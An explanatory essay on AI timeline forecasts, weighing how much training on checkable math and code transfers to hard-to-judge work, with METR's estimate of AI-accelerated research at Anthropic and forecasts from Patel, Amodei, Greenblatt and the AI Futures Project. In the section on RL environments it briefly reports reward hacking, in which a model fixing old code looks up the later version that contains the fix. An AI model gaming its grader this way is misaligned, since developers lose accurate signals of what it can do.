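Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. Suppose each contributed one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three, so they need to improve three times as fast. If algorithms provided two thirds of the progress to begin with, they need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the overall speed-up and AI's share of it.

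Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally, and progress is proportional to the square root of their product:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

If AI speeds up only labor, labor has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, so going two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labor. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra's final estimate is about ten times as much labor. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. That is close to Cotra's estimate, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

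Cotra's estimate is hard to reconcile with a speed-up limited to easy-to-verify work. Under Amdahl's law, researchers could work ten times as fast only if AI sped up at least 90% of what they did. If the estimate is right, either AI also helps a lot with hard-to-check work, or researchers have replaced much of that work with cheap experiments. Either would weaken Greenblatt's case for an early bottleneck. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's main estimate.

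But small changes to the starting figure change the result a lot. With METR's low figure of 1.3 instead of 2, and equal contributions from algorithms and compute, the same steps give a labor speed-up of about 2.6 before the adjustment for harder ideas. AI could produce that by speeding up a little over 60% of the work. The public evidence therefore supports a real speed-up but can't show how far it extends beyond checkable tasks.

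### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. As Cotra summarizes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

In a document published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic was less sure and called a speed-up of more than twofold plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July.

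Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the securities filing for going public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its amended S-1 of November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast by people with far better information than outsiders have, rather than a second measurement that confirms METR's.

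Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by the time of METR's report. This is uncertain because the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate in the past, while METR compared it with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa notes that part of that period was relatively slow for Anthropic, which would make the later speed-up look larger.

### Whether faster research would reach other work

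METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up is based on benchmark scores, so it mostly shows that AI helps researchers make models better at well-specified tasks. It can't show whether faster research would make AI good at hard-to-verify work. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain.

Progress on easy-to-verify tasks might be enough if it speeds up pretraining research. Developers can automatically measure how well a model predicts text, so researchers can use AI to help test some improvements at small scale without grading essays. If Greenblatt is right about where taste comes from, faster pretraining research would improve a model's judgment even with no transfer from math and code. But researchers would still have to confirm the improvements in large training runs, which are among the most expensive parts of AI research to check.

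Researchers could also look for better ways to train models directly on open-ended work. To know whether a new method had improved legal judgment, for example, they would need a good way to measure it, and current models seem to be bad at designing such measures. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR extended its tests to longer and more open-ended tasks, including designing new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People can design the measures and have AI build and run them, but then human judgment limits the pace of progress again.

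A model by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, estimates how much slower progress on hard-to-verify tasks might delay AI development. It adapts a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project by separating two kinds of research judgment. One is knowing which small-scale gains will survive at full scale, which researchers can learn by running the large version. The other is knowing whether a better score reflects something of real value, which is much harder to check. In the model, AI surpasses top human experts in June 2027 if both kinds improve at the same rate, and in February 2029 if the second improves at a sixth of that rate.

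In this model, slow progress on the hardest kind of judgment delays the result by 20 months but doesn't prevent it. This supports the argument from checkable work fairly strongly, because the slower rate is meant to represent the difficulty that skeptics raise. But the model still assumes that this judgment improves as AI progresses in general, and that improvement has to come from pretraining, transfer or some new kind of training. The sixfold difference in rates is also assumed rather than measured.

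## How optimistic and pessimistic forecasts treat transfer

In November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the AI researcher Ege Erdil compared forecasts on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, but Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, found less disagreement than he had expected. Kokotajlo gave a chance of over 50%, and Erdil around 20%, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

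Forecasters can reach very different dates from the same benchmark scores because the scores don't determine how soon AI will do work that no program can grade. Each forecast also needs an assumption about transfer or domain expansion, which forecasters don't always state.

### Patel's argument against short timelines

A year earlier, Patel was on the pessimistic side. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon shouldn't be enthusiastic about RLVR. By AGI he meant something like AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. His argument has four steps:

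1. AI developers pay for separate training environments to teach individual skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel.
2. A system that learned the way people do wouldn't need them, because it could pick up such skills on the job.
3. The spending therefore suggests that developers don't expect their models to learn this way soon.
4. Most jobs require this kind of learning, so AI that can do most jobs isn't close.

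If models will soon learn on the job, the environments are pointless. If they won't, AGI isn't imminent.

For step 2, Patel points out that people don't rehearse every program they might need. He also argues that hardware can't be the main obstacle in robotics, because a person can learn to do useful work with existing robots by remote control after very little practice. Yet developers have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach a robot to fold laundry.

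Patel illustrates step 4 with a story about a biologist who examines slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner said they could easily train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist's next small task would need another custom training run. Employers value human workers because nobody has to build a training process for every part of their job.

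The argument combines transfer with learning on the job, which is improvement from a little practice at the task itself. A model can have one without the other. It might use an unfamiliar spreadsheet program well at the first attempt and still be no better at it after a month. Patel's examples are mostly about learning on the job, though a model's inability to learn this way is a much bigger problem when transfer is weak.

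Step 3 is the weakest. A developer that expected far better learners in five years would still buy environments now, because it has models to sell in the meantime. Patel considered the related objection that teaching a skill once in training is more efficient than having copies of the model learn it again for each customer. He agreed about browsers and other common tools, but thought people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

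He also distrusted how forecasters extrapolate RL. Pretraining had improved along a clear trend over many orders of magnitude of compute, and he thought people were using that record to justify optimism about RLVR, which had no comparable public trend. He cited Toby Ord's estimate that RL compute would have to grow about a million-fold to produce a gain similar to one GPT generation. Patel expected human-level learning on the job to take another 5 to 10 years and AGI to arrive within "the next decade or two".

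### What developers buy

The industry Patel described is growing. For Epoch AI's FAQ on RL environments, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the startups that supply them. Many environments imitate a commercial product. In a copy of Airbnb, for example, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and a grader checks its answer. One copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one task.

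| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One especially complex software task | Up to $20,000, rarely |
| Compute to train on one task | About $2,400 |

According to press reports, Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the year from September 2025. At typical prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Training on them would cost another $1.2 billion to $12 billion in compute, so a cheap task with a faulty grader can easily waste more money on compute than it saves on the purchase price.

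Expanding into new domains at this scale is also hard to manage. Interviewees worried most about reward hacking, for example when a model repairing old code looks up the later version that contains the fix. They said it was fairly easy to find experts but hard to supervise them and check their tasks. One researcher complained that many suppliers produce buggy imitation websites that are useless for training.

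This evidence supports step 1 but doesn't settle why developers want the environments. One founder expected demand for office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, to "explode" because developers look for work that is valuable and easy to measure. That sounds like Patel's picture of developers adding skills one at a time. But a researcher at a newer AI company wanted similar tasks that draw on common skills, which makes more sense if the buyer hopes for transfer. Another founder said math tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. This fits the GURU experiment, where training on math helped other subjects less than training on those subjects helped math.

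### Amodei's reply

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Patel put the argument to Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who replied with a comparison to early language models. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of literary text, and getting better at predicting that text didn't help much with other kinds. It trained GPT-2 on a broad sample of the internet, and the model began to do tasks it had never seen. Given a list of house sizes and prices, GPT-2 could continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression.

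Amodei thinks RL is going the same way, from math competitions to code and then to many other tasks, and that it generalizes more as the training gets broader. On his account, Anthropic buys environments for variety rather than to cover every skill. He also said that "substantial generalization" from checkable to uncheckable tasks was already happening. If he is right, step 3 of Patel's argument fails, because a developer that expected excellent transfer would still want many environments.

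One weakness in the comparison is that GPT-2's varied training text already existed on the internet, whereas someone has to build each reinforcement learning environment. We also don't know how much variety is enough. Training on all six GURU domains gave only slight signs of helping with tasks outside them, but six sets of short questions are much closer in variety to the books GPT-1 was trained on than to the internet. Amodei has seen far better evidence than outsiders have, but he gave no examples of this generalization in that part of the interview, and his company benefits if people believe him.

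Patel asked why anyone would build environments for Slack if models could learn as they went. Amodei said that models already learn and adapt well within a single long context of up to a million tokens. He placed this somewhere between short-term and long-term human learning. This is part of what Patel wants, but a model loses what it learned when the context ends.

Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. He expected AI to handle software engineering from start to finish in one or two years. Apart from wars and other disruptions, his remaining doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a Mars mission or writing a novel. Patel thought singling out such tasks showed a lack of faith in generalization. Amodei answered that even in the bad case many of the gains would carry over, though not fully.

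A commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* defended the AI 2027 scenario with an argument that relies much less on transfer. Even if AI needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person to learn a job, tens of thousands of copies could practice at once while other copies find gaps in their skills and build environments to fill them. With 10,000 copies, a skill that takes a person a year of practice would take about five weeks, not counting the time to build the environments and train the model. The commenter admits that this wouldn't work for learning to win a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. The approach also depends on AI being able to build good graders, which current models seem to be bad at.

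### Greenblatt's forecasts

Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts fall between these views. In the 2025 Redwood Research post on RL environments, Greenblatt expected no jump above the trend, because a steady supply of advances produces the trend, even though each one looks big enough from inside a company to break it. Greenblatt counted perhaps two real breaks in about 20 years: deep learning at scale and possibly large-scale pretraining.

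The post considers whether models might soon become able to build their own environments, causing progress to take off. Greenblatt expected a gradual change, because AI would help people build mediocre environments before it could build good ones alone. Building good ones alone might require 80% reliability on tasks that take a person 24 hours, which seemed about three years away. Greenblatt also discussed a rumored OpenAI advance in verification, linked to its gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The advance might help with work that is harder to check, such as writing clean code, but Greenblatt guessed it was worth less than three months of progress on software agents.

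Extrapolating the trend in software tasks doesn't require an estimate of transfer. The trend already reflects whatever transfer and domain expansion developers have achieved, and it will continue if they keep achieving about as much. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated a doubling in task length every 170 days and put 80% reliability on month-long tasks about four years away. But the trend covers only easily checked software tasks, and Greenblatt expected real-world usefulness to lag behind it.

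In early 2026 Greenblatt raised the estimated probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. Greenblatt gave several reasons in the Redwood Research post announcing the change. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had beaten Greenblatt's expectations, and Opus 4.6 did so soon afterwards. Models had completed huge projects whose results could be checked, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. Greenblatt also expected a large increase in training compute during 2026.

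Greenblatt's probability almost doubled because models had done so well on checkable work, which suggested that they were more capable in general and might speed up AI research. Better transfer wasn't among the reasons, and Greenblatt was still pessimistic about research taste.

The post's median dates still put "parity" in other work years after parity in AI research. Greenblatt expected the leading AI company to reach parity in AI research in early 2031, meaning that it would lose less by firing all its human researchers than by going back to 2020-era AI. The median for parity in everything needed to maintain the AI industry and win wars, from mining to strategy, was late 2034. The post warns that subtracting one median from the other overstates the typical delay. These figures predate METR's assessment of Anthropic.

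Greenblatt's account of where taste comes from should be testable on existing models. Kourabi and Dylan Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training and RL alone. If taste comes mainly from pretraining or from RL in the same field, it should hardly have improved across these models in fields where OpenAI did little RL.

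### AI 2027 and the model that followed it

The best-known optimistic forecast of the pace of AI, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story about how AI might progress to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later.

In their scenario, models become good enough at judging subjective work, such as the quality of a finished product, for developers to train on that work much as they already train on math and code. The scenario depends mainly on this domain expansion rather than on math training making models better at everything else. It requires a generation–verification gap for most kinds of work. The rubric experiments with strong judges offer some support for this assumption, but the AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on freelance projects scored newer models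 far too high.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a mathematical model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It divides progress into three stages:

1. AI automates coding. The stage ends with an "automated coder", which can replace a leading developer's entire coding staff.
2. AI's research taste catches up with that of the best human researcher. The result is a "superhuman AI researcher".
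3. AI improves itself until it matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and eventually becomes superintelligent.

Having a separate stage for taste is a real concession to the pessimists, because it allows for the possibility that AI can fully automate coding while its judgment still lags. The length of this second stage depends on how good AI's taste is when coding is fully automated, how fast that taste then improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research. Estimating the first two requires an assumption about transfer from coding to research judgment.

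For example, if AI's taste is 3 units below the best researcher's when the automated coder arrives, and improves by 3 units a year, the second stage takes one year. If coding practice improves taste less, so that the gap is 6 units and the improvement only 1.5 units a year, the stage takes four years. These numbers are invented, but the team says that many of its own parameter values are also partly guesses.

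The model also assumes that ability at AI research translates into ability at other work. The team calls this translation "very rough", and the model has no separate stage in which AI has to learn law or management. It leaves out the cost of building graders and environments for each field, because it implicitly assumes that progress on data is proportional to progress on algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the modelers, thought that including data would probably delay the dates a bit. Lifland moved the median date for automated coding from the model's late 2030 to mid 2032, partly for that reason but more because the model might contain mistakes. Kokotajlo named learning on the job and efficient use of data as the two most plausible limits of current methods, so he took Patel's worry seriously, though he expected a much earlier date.

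In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), evidence that was nearly all about software shortened forecasts for other cognitive work too. Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. They now thought the METR time horizon was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half, and Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. Their medians for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything also moved earlier by about a year and a half, roughly as much as their coding medians.

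### The November 2026 update

METR's assessment of Anthropic then had a much larger effect. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would follow before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

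They calculated from METR's estimates that AI alone was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as before. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026, so they kept only the simulations in which it happened. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

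In the typical surviving future, AI's research taste had already matched a median human researcher's by September 2026. Nobody measured this. It follows from the speed-up and the model's assumptions about what causes speed-ups. It is hard to reconcile with the poor judgment that models showed in Epoch AI's work tests that autumn, or with their weak scores on the TASTE benchmark. Anthropic's unreleased models may have much better taste. But if the speed-up came mostly from fast coding and cheap experiments, the filtered model wrongly attributes that progress to taste, and the next stage could take longer than it predicts.

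Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to a later step. People with long timelines usually think the obstacle comes after AI research is automated, when AI still needs data from other fields. METR studied only AI research, so its findings shouldn't change their minds. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck in hard-to-verify tasks plausible but doesn't claim to have shown it exists.

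Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made researchers as productive as some calculations suggest. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be more willing to lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to working about 1.3 times as fast, enough to speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. The two companies may differ, and Tadepalli thinks the true speedup is somewhat higher than 1.3, but the gap between 1.3 and 7 is very large.

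Mowshowitz also thinks some people overreacted. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also criticizes many forecasters for not changing their views months before METR's report. But he accepts the step that Tadepalli disputes, and expects a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to AI that can do all white-collar work.

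### Why Patel changed his forecast

Patel's reversal is probably the most informative of these changes, because he hardly changed his view of the models. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and to match the best human AI researchers in a couple of years, or possibly only a couple of months.

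In December 2025, Patel found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build AGI. By November 2026, he expected something very close to that to happen. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says current models are worse than people at almost everything. He notes that GPT-6 can solve a famous open problem in mathematics but "can't be my video editor".

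Patel changed his mind because of mathematics, where AI had solved extremely hard, well-defined problems but showed little sign that it could ask deep questions or invent new fields. This is a serious limitation in mathematics, because the purpose is human understanding. In AI research, Patel argues, developers mostly want to know whether a new method trains a better model, and they don't need a theory of why. Persistent trial and error, combined with ideas from neighboring fields, could therefore advance AI research considerably.

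Cindy Wu objected on X that this leaves out the hardest part, turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel replied that good measures already exist. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether it could work out general relativity from texts written before 1700. He also argued that learning methods are general even when a model's skills are not. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, for translation, but it also works for images.

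That example supports his case less than it seems to, because the transformer worked on images only after people trained it on images. The method was general, but it still needed suitable data in each field. For legal judgment, developers would also need a reward. Patel answers the point about data with a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2026 than better architectures did, and that most of the improvement came from filtering and synthetic data, which AI researchers can work on without expertise in other fields. But filtering existing text is much easier than grading a legal argument, which developers would need to do to provide a reward.

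The video game test is a better answer because it measures how quickly a model learns something new, the ability Patel said was missing. If AI researchers, human or artificial, can improve that score, they may be able to build a model that learns a lawyer's work from a lawyer's feedback, without thousands of graded attempts. Then neither transfer from math nor a large supply of environments would matter much.

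### How the forecasts have done so far

| Forecast | Transfer | Domain expansion | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, December 2025 | Weak | Too slow, one skill at a time | AGI in a decade or two |
| Amodei, interviewed by Patel, February 2026 | Grows with the variety of training | Serves mainly to increase transfer | 90% for a "country of geniuses" within ten years |
| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research, early 2026 | Weak for taste | Continues as part of the trend | Just under 30% for automated AI research by the end of 2028 |
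| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | Not the main route | Models learn to judge subjective work | AGI most likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Research ability brings general ability | Data keeps pace with algorithms | 35–65% for automated white-collar work before 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | Weak for skills, strong for learning methods | AI research finds a way | Better than top experts in every field by 2030 |

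Amodei's is the only forecast in the table that relies mainly on skills spreading from trained tasks to untrained ones. The others expect developers to find new rewards, or expect AI research to solve the problem. Weak transfer in small experiments therefore directly challenges Amodei's forecast, but challenges Patel's newer view much less.

On checkable work, the people who expected fast progress have been more accurate. Greenblatt's 2025 extrapolation used a doubling time of 170 days, which multiplies the time horizon by about 4.4 in a year. In early 2026, Redwood Research reported that the time horizon had doubled every three and a half months during 2025, or grown nearly 11-fold a year. The comparison is rough because the first figure was for tasks at 80% reliability and the second for 50%. Greenblatt had argued only that better environments wouldn't push progress above the trend. Progress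 did exceed the trend, but outsiders can't tell how much of the difference came from environments.

*AI 2027*, a scenario with dated predictions, has held up better than many people expected. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who were grading their own forecast, found that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this to 75%, and other ways of averaging gave anything from 58% to 84%. The team's December 2025 model moved the date for full coding automation three to five years later, largely because they had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before then. By November 2026, they estimated that this speed-up was five months ahead of the original scenario, so the more careful model did worse on that point than the scenario it replaced.

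But the scenario's success so far is almost no evidence about whether models can learn to judge subjective work, since the scenario depends on this ability mainly in its predictions for the period still to come. A forecast can also be right about the speed of progress for reasons unrelated to transfer, such as growth in compute.

Amodei's record is mixed. In 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic and at some of its customers, but called it a very weak criterion. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 looks much worse. Greenblatt gave it about a 6% chance in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. In November 2026 the newest models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

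Patel's December 2025 essay described models better than it predicted their progress. Models remained uneven through 2026, and he still says they lack basic abilities to learn. But he also wrote that models were becoming more useful only at the rate people with long timelines predict. The steep rise in Remote Labor Index scores doesn't fit that claim well, and he later abandoned the long timeline.

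The next test of these forecasts may come soon. If AI matches the best AI researchers in 2027 but needs years more to do expert legal or managerial work, the bottleneck Tadepalli suspects is real, and the AI Futures Project was too optimistic about how AI research ability would carry over to other work. If AI can do the other work within months, the pessimists overestimated the importance of transfer, even if they were right that there was little of it.
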